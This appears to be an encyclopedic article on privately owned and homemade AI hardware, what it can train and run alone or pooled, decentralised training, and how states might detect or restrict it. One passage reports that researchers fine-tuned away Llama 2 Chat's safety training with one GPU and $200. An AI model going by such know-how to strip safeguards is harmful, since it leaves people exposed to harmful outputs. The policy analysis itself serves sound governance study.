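# Unlicensed and homemade AI hardware in private hands, and how states might detect and restrict it

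## What home AI hardware is and why states might control it

Home AI hardware is computing equipment that a private person owns and uses to run or train artificial intelligence models. It is usually a desktop computer with one or two graphics cards, though at the upper end it may be a rack of second-hand data-centre processors. The idea that a state might license, register or restrict such machines comes from compute governance, which *Compute Governance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes as the branch of AI policy "concerned with controlling and governing access to computational resources". Rules of this kind are in force for exports of AI chips and for the developers of some very large models. Rules for people who own a machine at home are mostly proposals, and much of the founding work on compute governance argued for leaving them unregulated.

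### How the hardware works

The most important part of home AI hardware is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers designed it to draw images, which means working out the colour of millions of dots at once, so it does many simple calculations side by side, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones in turn. Each of the GPU's calculations is slower, but it finishes a large batch sooner. AI models also need many simple calculations, because they produce answers by multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers began to train models on GPUs.

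Manufacturers now sell two families of these processors. An AI chip is designed or sold mainly for training and running AI models in data centres. One example is Nvidia's H100, which cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A consumer GPU is a graphics card sold to the public that can also do AI work. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that the best consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But it also estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer cards in 2025.

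Training produces or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one. Training a model takes far more computing than using it once. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a large model might take a few dozen chips, compared with the thousands used to train it. They also point out that most AI computing goes to inference, because millions of people use the models. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 per cent of its AI workload. Fine-tuning, which falls between training and inference, is a short extra round of training that adjusts a finished model and takes far less computing than making one.

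The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as working out the tip on a restaurant bill. FLOP counts the work done and FLOP/s the rate, as litres measure water and litres per minute a tap. Sastry and colleagues give the H100 a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about a day and a half to match one second of that chip. Training is larger still. Take the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and assume, as Sastry and colleagues do, that a chip sustains 30 per cent of its peak speed:

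time on one H100 = (2 × 10^25) ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.7 × 10^10 seconds, or more than 2,100 years.

That is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing rate. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents in *Our latest work*, or about two and a half each. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing rate grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long chains of actions, grew 4.6 times.

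Memory matters because a chip has to hold the model and keep rereading it. For every token (a word or piece of one) the chip loads the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain on the engineering blog of the cloud company DigitalOcean. Picture a cook who must reread the entire recipe book before adding each ingredient: a faster knife would not help much. As a rough ceiling,

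tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the model.

AMD's MI325X reads 6 terabytes a second from memory and the newer MI355X reads 8, so they could generate at most 30 and 40 tokens a second, respectively, for one user of a 200-gigabyte model.

The links between chips matter most in training, where the chips in a cluster (a set of chips connected to work on one task) must constantly exchange partial results. Slow links can make training impractically slow. Video games gain nothing from a hundred linked graphics cards, which is why policy writers are interested in using link speed to distinguish industrial AI from other computing.

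### What counts as homemade, and what "unlicensed" can mean

Homemade hardware comes in three grades. An assembled machine is one its owner put together from purchased parts, as hobbyists have long done with gaming computers. A modified machine contains a part that somebody altered after purchase. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit consumer GPUs with upgraded memory or rebuild them to fit data centres. A fabricated machine would run on a chip that private persons had made themselves. This would be a very different undertaking, since nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Epoch AI gives the weight of one as 165 tons.

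A regulator would have to trace each grade differently. An assembled machine passes through manufacturers and shops, where a state can attach duties to the sale. A modified machine may no longer match the specification its maker sold it under. A fabricated machine would have no outside maker to regulate, only suppliers of materials and equipment.

"Unlicensed" is the harder word to define because it implies that a licence exists. Sastry and colleagues described four ways in which governments were already intervening in compute in early 2024: investing in domestic capacity, subsidising access, controlling exports, and requiring reports from the largest developers. They did not list a permit to own a machine. Two related licences do exist. US export licensing applies to anyone who ships a controlled chip abroad. When IAPS wrote, consumer cards could qualify for an exception because their makers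 did not design or market them for data centres. Nvidia's driver licence is a private contract covering the software that makes a graphics card work, and it forbids the use of many consumer cards in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought gaming GPUs in bulk and linked them for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. Neither licence prevents someone from running a model on a single card at home.

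Licences that could apply to such a person are still only proposals. One is a legal permit to hold or use more than a set amount of hardware, which its early advocates proposed only for very large amounts. Another is offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic permit. O'Gara and colleagues present it as something governments might choose in future if the risks warranted it. Until a state adopts such a scheme, a home AI machine is unlicensed only in the sense that there is no licence to apply for. If a state did require owners to report their hardware, any machine left unreported would be undeclared, and most of the proposed detection methods are meant for that situation.

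### Two separate worries

A state might want to control machines this small for two reasons. Private individuals could use them to train dangerous new systems without the tests and reports that laws require of large developers. They could also run systems that someone else has already trained and released, with the safeguards removed. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine, and change it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used a single GPU and $200 to fine-tune away the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The modified model answered harmful requests in the vast majority of cases, although Meta had invested in safety testing before the release.

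A state worried about training can set a compute threshold (an amount of training FLOP or of hardware above which a rule applies) and look for the few places able to cross it, because training a large model takes a great deal of computing over weeks or months. Running a downloaded model doesn't require computing on that scale. Sastry and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to detect which computers are running individual copies, and copies spread easily once the weights are online. A limit on training does even less to control a model that already exists, since a company has already trained it, perhaps lawfully and in another country, and the home user only needs enough hardware for inference.

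They argued that governments must check models during development, before copies get out, because nobody can find every deployment. The argument is sound for models still under development, but it doesn't help with a model whose weights are already on thousands of private disks. They concede this, writing that risks from systems needing little compute call for other kinds of policy. Such policies might target the decision to release weights or the harmful act itself. Restricting home inference through hardware would mean regulating machines far below any threshold meant for training, including ones that people also use for games, video editing and schoolwork.

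Specialised models make the division less clear. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Executive Order 14110, in force in the US from October 2023 to January 2025, allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for others. So some training, too, may happen well below the scale at which general-purpose models attract notice.

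### The early case for regulating only large-scale compute

In 2024 the people who developed compute governance considered small hardware and chose to exempt it, partly for practical reasons. Training a frontier model took thousands of specialised chips, and IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, needs industrial cooling, and sits in a building that satellites can photograph, while a single chip draws about as much power as a microwave oven. Sastry and colleagues added that chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects, so officials can count them and sellers can withhold them, and that a handful of firms control their production.

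The cost also excluded ordinary people. The executive order asked for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much computing would cost at least $100 million. The inputs they list give roughly $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4 and about $500 million for one at the threshold, which strengthens their point that no individual consumer, or even a university laboratory, would operate at that level.

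There was also a moral reason to leave small-scale computing alone. Almost everything people do now passes through a computer, so monitoring all computation would expose private life, whereas data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. Sastry and colleagues therefore list excluding small-scale and non-AI compute as the first of their safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise limits its verification schemes to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, expressly to avoid intruding on smaller uses. O'Gara and colleagues call it more feasible and more desirable to focus on frontier developers than on start-ups and academics.

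*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, is hostile to the 2024 paper but accepts the practical half of its argument. It notes that one GPU can be ordered on Amazon, while a large number requires a deal with one of two or three major suppliers. At least in theory, the essay prefers a neutral cap on compute to licences. It objects to registries because the writer expects a state that documents something in detail to end up controlling it.

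The early case rests on a weak premise, that home machines are harmless because the models they can run are a step behind the frontier. O'Gara and colleagues reasoned that the models of 2024 gave malicious users only limited help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the systems to worry about were those at the frontier. But they also noted that these capabilities were growing, and if frontier models become dangerous, models a step behind them may be dangerous too.

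### What reopened the question

Three developments have put pressure on the exemption. The most obvious is the release of strong open-weight models, which gives home users the product of training runs they could not afford. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats Kimi K2.6 as the most capable open model at the time and expects smaller, cheaper models to quickly match the frontier models of the day. The falling cost of capability makes open weights matter more, because a model that is free to download can still be too big to run on a desktop computer.

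The compute and money needed for a given level of AI capability are falling quickly. By one estimate based on Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Three years at that rate would cut the requirement 216-fold, but the estimate comes from a statistical analysis of frontier models and is weak evidence of how long the trend will last. For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Part of that fall comes from economic forces among sellers, which don't help someone running a model on their own card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* offers more direct evidence, finding that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

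Sastry and colleagues anticipated this, and their reply depends on whether absolute or relative capability matters. If the danger comes from having the best system, cheaper computing changes little, because whoever has the most chips will still be ahead and still be visible. But if it comes from crossing a fixed threshold, such as being able to help design a pathogen, the price of doing so drops every year until it is within a private budget, and a better model in a government laboratory may not undo the harm. Defenders might use their lead to prepare, so the delay before a capability reaches home machines matters a lot, and a year is not very long to prepare.

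The remaining development is decentralised training, in which machines in many places train one model over ordinary internet connections. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called massive decentralised training technically infeasible at the time, but granted that nothing fundamental ruled it out. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that it has since become more feasible, though he models a well-resourced developer and not a hobbyist. Decentralised training weakens the assumption that serious training must happen in one conspicuous building. How much it helps private owners depends partly on their GPUs. IAPS expected the gap between consumer and data-centre GPUs to widen, because data-centre GPUs were improving faster and manufacturers had reasons to keep cheap cards poor at large AI jobs, but it thought the trend could reverse. If it does, a rule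 that exempts consumer GPUs because they are not AI chips will exempt hardware with much the same capabilities.

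## What home machines can train and run, alone and pooled

Private owners can run much better models than they can train. Running a finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold it, while training one from scratch requires a fixed and very large number of FLOP, which can take a small machine decades.

### Training on one machine

The length of a training run is the amount of work divided by the speed at which the chips really do it:

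training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. It never reaches 100 per cent, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a draft treaty on its website If Anyone Builds It that would put every cluster above 16 H100s under supervision. MIRI calculated how much training someone could do with exactly 16, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. This format stores numbers more coarsely than 16-bit arithmetic and doubles an H100's speed to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

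time to reach 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the treaty would monitor training, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which it would ban training. MIRI calls its assumptions "realistic but optimistic", so a real owner would probably need longer. The 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

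A serious hobbyist is more likely to own four high-end consumer GPUs. At IAPS's ratio of three such cards to one H100, the machine would have a twelfth of the computing power of MIRI's cluster. It would need about 88 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 24 years to reach 10^24.

A training run on gaming cards makes it possible to check the ratio. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a language model of 2 billion parameters from scratch on RTX 5090s, Nvidia's high-end gaming cards, using 24 of them at first and 96 later. The usual way to estimate the work is:

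training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many operations. With 2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The cards ran for 22,514 GPU-hours, so each averaged about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

That is a fifth of the useful speed MIRI assumes for an H100. At that rate, four cards would take about 140 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 38 years to reach 10^24. But MIRI assumes unusually high utilization for the H100. If an H100 sustains only 30 per cent of its 16-bit peak, as Sastry and colleagues assume, an RTX 5090 is about two-thirds as fast. A third is a reasonable middle figure, but the card's measured speed is a better guide than any ratio to what a hobbyist could do.

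By the same arithmetic, each card did about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the phase with 24 cards and 1.9 × 10^14 in the phase with 96, which suggests that output per card falls as owners add cards. The team also changed its configuration between the two phases, so communication between cards may not explain the whole drop.

Luo and colleagues report that their best model beats Qwen2-1.5B and comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The computing cost less than $6,900 at rental prices. By the same accounting, reproducing SmolLM3-3B, an openly documented model with 3 billion parameters, would cost $719,000. They attribute the saving to cheap cards, 8-bit arithmetic, a better method of adjusting parameters, and careful choice and ordering of the training text. The $6,900 covers only the hours of the final run, and the work took a university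 team with considerable expertise. Still, somebody with four RTX 5090s could repeat it in about eight months using the published recipe and data. The resulting model would be small compared with GPT-4, which took about 1,200 times as much training.

### How memory limits training

The formula assumes that the model fits in the machine. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the cards must hold the parameters, the adjustments to them, a running record of earlier adjustments, and the intermediate results of each calculation. At 16 bits each, 7 billion parameters alone take up 14 gigabytes, which nearly fills a 16-gigabyte gaming card.

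Software can partly overcome the memory limits of consumer cards. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) describes a training program that discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later, and keeps data in the computer's ordinary memory until the card needs it. The program can train or fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one 16-gigabyte card, or a 32-billion-parameter model on a workstation with four RTX 4090s, at a utilisation of about 50 per cent.

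But a model that fits on the cards can still take years to train. Developers commonly use at least 20 tokens of text for each parameter, and at that rate a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Four cards running at the speed Luo and colleagues achieved would take nearly five years. The same cards could fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens in six to seven hours. A private owner can therefore readily alter a model they could never have trained from scratch, which matters more for concerns about released weights than for concerns about new models.

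### Running finished models at home

A trained model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so home users compress models to 4 bits and accept some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a 20-billion-parameter model needs about 10 gigabytes, plus some working space.

| Home machine | Rough price | Largest model it can comfortably hold at 4 bits |
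|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 16 GB of memory | No separate purchase | Under 24 billion parameters |
| One high-end consumer GPU | $2,000 | About 36 billion |
| Four such cards with 24 GB each | $8,000, plus the computer | About 150 billion |
| Desktop with several hundred GB of memory | $5,600 or more | Several hundred billion |

The laptop limit comes from *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which puts models of 24 to 28 billion parameters out of reach of a 16-gigabyte machine. The one-card figure comes from Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, which announced an open model of 36 billion parameters. According to the company, compressed versions fit comfortably on off-the-shelf GPUs. The four-card row is arithmetic. The prices come from a newsletter article, Medallurgy's *The Inference Shift*, and are only a rough guide. The article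 lists a $5,600 Mac Studio desktop for running DeepSeek-V3, an open model of 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits that model would fill about 336 gigabytes, so a buyer might well have to spend more or compress it further. DeepSeek-V3 is also no longer among the strongest open models.

Even these memory limits are not absolute, because part of a model can stay on disk. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which have many parts but use only a few for each token. The Hugging Face post describes software that keeps the constantly used parts in memory and reads the others from disk when a token needs them. Its author tried this on a small model and hopes to apply it to models larger than a laptop's memory. Disks are much slower than memory, so those models would run more slowly.

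Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, cite a 2025 study in which models under 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7 per cent of single-turn chat and reasoning questions. Small models handle single questions better than long chains of work. Dunnmon and colleagues want the US government to encourage local inference, but they would still send the hardest queries to a data centre. The same study found that useful answers per unit of energy on local machines improved by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips 1.7. Limits on new consumer chips would not restrict better models, the larger source of improvement.

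How far home users lag behind the frontier depends on two delays. Open-weight developers need time to match the best closed models, and then the resulting capability has to fit on an affordable machine. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, addresses only the first delay, extrapolating that open models will match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's earlier finding that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year covers both delays, but it dates from 2025. On the second delay, Medallurgy reports that the best open model of 2024 needed a $55,000 server, and that by early 2025 compressed models of the same generation ran on a $2,000 card.

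People can also pool machines for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to networks such as Petals, which split a single request among computers in different places. It warns that many small deployments might together rival a large one without any of them being big enough to notice, and its fallback is to control the accelerators. Such controls are even harder to apply to one person using a downloaded model, because the accelerator is an ordinary graphics card.

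### Training over ordinary internet connections

The Hugging Face post also describes training a 2.7-billion-parameter mixture of experts for $200 in a relay, passing the run from one GPU to the next. This lets people pool the cost, but adding more participants doesn't finish the training sooner, because each step depends on the one before.

To save time, machines must work at once. They usually do this through data parallelism, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and reads different text. After every batch, the machines average their gradients, the lists of small adjustments to the parameters that each has computed from its text. This exchange takes moments inside a data centre but is far too slow over home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows this with DeepSeek-V3. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second,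 one exchange would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take some 5,000 years.

Low-communication training makes the exchanges between machines rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the combined result of those steps. The method lost only a little quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. Machines can also send each number with fewer digits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Newer versions of DiLoCo send one part of the model while calculation continues on the others.

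When groups of machines train separate copies of a model, the copies drift apart, and merging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to get the same result.

Data parallelism also requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Model parallelism gives each machine only some of the model's layers, so a small card can help train a big model. The machines must then pass intermediate results along the chain at every step, and a dropped connection can interrupt training. Pluralis, a company that organises public training runs, reduces this traffic by compressing the results up to 100 times. Slow links also matter less for wider models, because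 computation grows with the square of a model's width while communication grows only in proportion to it.

### What the public runs have achieved

Volunteers were training models together well before several start-ups took up the idea. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on a standard machine with eight V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) counted about $145 million in venture capital behind the start-ups. They distinguish this kind of community run, which involves private owners, from distributed training, in which one company links its own data centres.

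The table below compares the main runs with a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the run behind xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The frontier has probably moved since, so the shares are probably too high. The FLOP figures for the three Pluralis runs come from applying the formula above to the token counts in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | Machines | Share of frontier run |
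|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | GPUs on several continents | 0.01% |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs | 0.0003% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | AI chips at separate sites | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Mostly Pluralis's own machines, some volunteers' | 0.005% |
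| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home GPUs and rented machines | 0.001% |

These runs show that the method works. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a small Alibaba model trained with similar compute, so the loss of quality was modest. INTELLECT-1's machines alternated between working alone for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for 7, so they spent about a sixth of their time waiting. According to Rahman, Covenant-72B's machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time calculating, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 open model, with substantially fewer training tokens.

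They are much weaker evidence that home machines can do the work. Node0-7.5B, which Pluralis trained on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world, has the clearest claim to be a home effort. It used 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in total, about what the 96 gaming cards in the Puro project performed in a day. The run was a first test of the system, and its participants came and went, so the comparison understates what 1,700 cards could do. A later snapshot from the Pluralis-8B run is better evidence. The Pluralis dashboard listed the swarm's peak speed as 28,420 trillion FLOP/s, equal to about 29 H100s. Pluralis supplied 92 per cent of that and outside contributors 8 per cent, or a little over two H100s. The swarm sustained 20.5 per cent of its peak speed, against 40 per cent for a comparable centralised system.

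Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised training run, used AI chips rather than home computers. So far, larger runs of this kind have looked less like hobbyists pooling gaming cards.

### Why reinforcement learning suits small machines

All the runs in the table are pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which is easy to divide among separate machines.

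A participating machine, or node, sends back finished text instead of gradients, which are far larger. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 60-megabit connection uploads in about 5 milliseconds. A full set of 8-bit gradients for a 10-billion-parameter model is 10 gigabytes and would take the same connection 22 minutes. The node also needs only enough memory to run the model, without the extra memory that training requires.

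The node also has to download new versions of the model, which takes more data than uploading. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fills 64 gigabytes and takes nearly half an hour to download at the average US home speed of 310 megabits a second. Developers let nodes work from a version that is a few steps out of date, often two to five, so that they can keep generating while a newer one downloads.

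Prime Intellect tried this at scale with INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The organisers discarded groups of attempts that taught the model nothing, which shifted more of the work to the contributors. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. But Kryś and colleagues cite benchmarks on which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though they add that the cause may be its reinforcement learning more generally rather than decentralisation.

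Nous Research also trained its 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3 partly this way. It took another company's base model and did all the further training over an internet-linked network, though the nodes were in data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect further training to suit scattered machines because it needs less communication. If they are right, the most likely use of pooled home computers is to improve a strong open-weight model that someone else has paid to pretrain.

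### How much of the world's hardware a frontier run would need

Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised training run has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, mainly because somebody would have to assemble the hardware.

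As a rough upper limit, Kryś and colleagues look at Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that speed for 100 days would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's total, if every machine ran at full capacity. At the utilisation of the Pluralis-8B swarm, the total would be about 4 × 10^24, before subtracting losses from merging so many copies. They add that protein simulation and AI training are different kinds of work, so the project's speed doesn't carry over directly.

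Epoch AI expects decentralised networks to fall short of the frontier this decade, though it thinks they could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It also notes that many data-centre chips may sit idle for long periods. Those chips would be a more convenient source of compute for such projects than home machines.

The most specific estimate of what consumer devices could do comes from *AI 2040* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It sets out "Plan A", a proposed agreement in which the United States and China would track AI chips and slow the development of superintelligence. No state has adopted it. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Plan A puts the hardware needed to train one frontier model at about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander concludes that no government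 could enlist so many devices in secret, so the plan can leave ordinary laptops and phones unrestricted. The Japanese site TIMEWELL notes that he rewrote some sections of the scenario, so he isn't a neutral source. TIMEWELL also found revisions to the scenario's supplements as late as 23 September 2026, so the estimate may change.

A rough calculation can test the estimate. If the world has six billion phones and computers, 5 to 10 per cent of them is 300 to 600 million devices. Training a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days requires about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful work, or 100 to 200 billion FLOP/s from each device. Each RTX 5090 in the Puro project did one to two thousand times as much. Recent phones are rated for considerably more than 200 billion FLOP/s, so the estimate seems to allow for idle time and poor connections. It may still be too optimistic about phones, since a phone can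 hold only a tiny part of a frontier model and would spend most of its time passing results along.

A more serious problem is that the estimate counts devices, while computing power is concentrated in a few of them. At Folding@home's peak, about 280,000 GPUs supplied roughly 94 per cent of the speed, and 4.8 million ordinary processors supplied the rest. The run above would also need about 280,000 RTX 5090s if nothing were lost in communication. The losses would be large, and extending Epoch AI's pattern far beyond the experiments behind it raises the number to several million cards. That is still about 0.1 per cent of six billion devices, so 5 to 10 per cent overstates how many machines an organiser would need if they could choose the best ones. The job still isn't feasible for private individuals, because they would have to buy or borrow billions of dollars' worth of graphics cards.

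The estimate also depends on the choice of frontier model. Frontier runs are growing faster than the stock of consumer hardware, so matching the newest model should take a rising share of that stock, while the share needed to reach a fixed capability should fall as algorithms improve.

Plan A allows for growth in consumer hardware. If production looks likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan suggests a tradable cap on consumer chips, a redesign that stops them from training AI, or both. Alexander expects that, at current rates, production won't reach that level until the mid-2030s, unless AI sets off an economic boom.

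### Responses to decentralised training, and what they cost

Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds by spreading a run over many small sites, each below any proposed reporting limit, though at much greater expense than in one data centre. The evidence is thinner at the largest scales, because his main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, which he extrapolates to models up to 300 times that size and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has plenty of good training text.

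*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that the detectability of frontier training "could erode within a decade". Kryś and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that low-communication methods change where chips can be located, but that a frontier run still needs a vast number of them and the companies with the most chips can use the same methods.

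Rahman rates six possible responses. None of them is in force for home machines, and the ratings are his own judgement.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
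| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman proposes requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips carry. That equals the memory of 16 H100s. Reporting rules for clusters have so far measured only computing speed, including the rule that US officials proposed under Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. But memory limits how large a model a site can train. He estimates that the memory threshold would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of an undeclared 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half. Each extra site means more purchases to trace and more employees who might reveal it.

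The rule would place almost no burden on private owners. It wouldn't count gaming cards, which use a different type of memory, and workstations with four to eight data-centre GPUs would fall below its threshold. It also wouldn't restrict a group of hobbyists using ordinary graphics cards. To cover them, a regulator would need a separate rule for consumer memory, which would burden ordinary owners much more.

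Monitoring internet traffic seems better suited to detecting home participants, because every pooled run has to exchange data. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of machines sends and which addresses it contacts, although cloud companies would have to share that information with one another. Rahman is sceptical. Most traffic is encrypted, which leaves only its volume and routing visible, and low-communication training doesn't need volumes that stand out from normal household use. In reinforcement learning, contributors upload even less. A state would therefore collect records on millions of connections with little chance of finding the few used for training.

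Capping internet speeds would work better against private groups, because slower connections sharply raise the cost of a pooled run. But a state would have to limit household speeds to far below current levels, which Rahman rejects as politically unacceptable. He has more confidence in chip registries, inspections and rewards for informants. These rely on information about purchases and people, and would catch a large operation much more easily than a single owner with four cards.

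## Building AI hardware privately: assembly, modification and chip making

States can use sales records, inspections and informants to find a machine only if it has left some trace outside its owner's home. The size of that trace depends on whether the owner assembled the machine from bought parts, had a part altered, or made the chip. Nobody has yet privately made a chip that could do useful AI work.

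### Assembled machines

Hobbyists who want to run models too big for one graphics card often buy several old cards. The developer blog Hellas describes a typical rig, which costs about $5,000 and uses four second-hand RTX 3090s, Nvidia gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, at $1,000 to $1,500 apiece. Many of the builders used to assemble cryptocurrency miners. The rigs are noisy, hot and unreliable, and the blog calls 1 per cent a generous estimate of the share of people who would want one at home.

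A buyer can also get 128 gigabytes of memory in a factory-built desktop for $2,499 to $4,699. These machines read memory more slowly. On the cheapest, a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 17 gigabytes produced about 9 tokens a second. The theoretical ceiling is about 15, which is the memory bandwidth of 256 gigabytes a second divided by the model's 17 gigabytes.

Factory-built desktops are easier to regulate than home-built ones because one company makes, numbers and sells the whole machine. A home-built machine has no serial number of its own. Its graphics cards carry their makers' numbers, but the owner can add or remove cards in an evening and buy them second-hand from strangers. Any legal duty would therefore have to attach to the graphics card, much as American firearms law attaches to a gun's frame or receiver.

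Even a record of graphics card sales would miss GPUs sold inside complete computers, so shops would have to report those sales too. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* puts the starting price of custom-built RTX 5090s in the US at $8,500 and notes that complete gaming computers containing the card sometimes cost less than the card alone.

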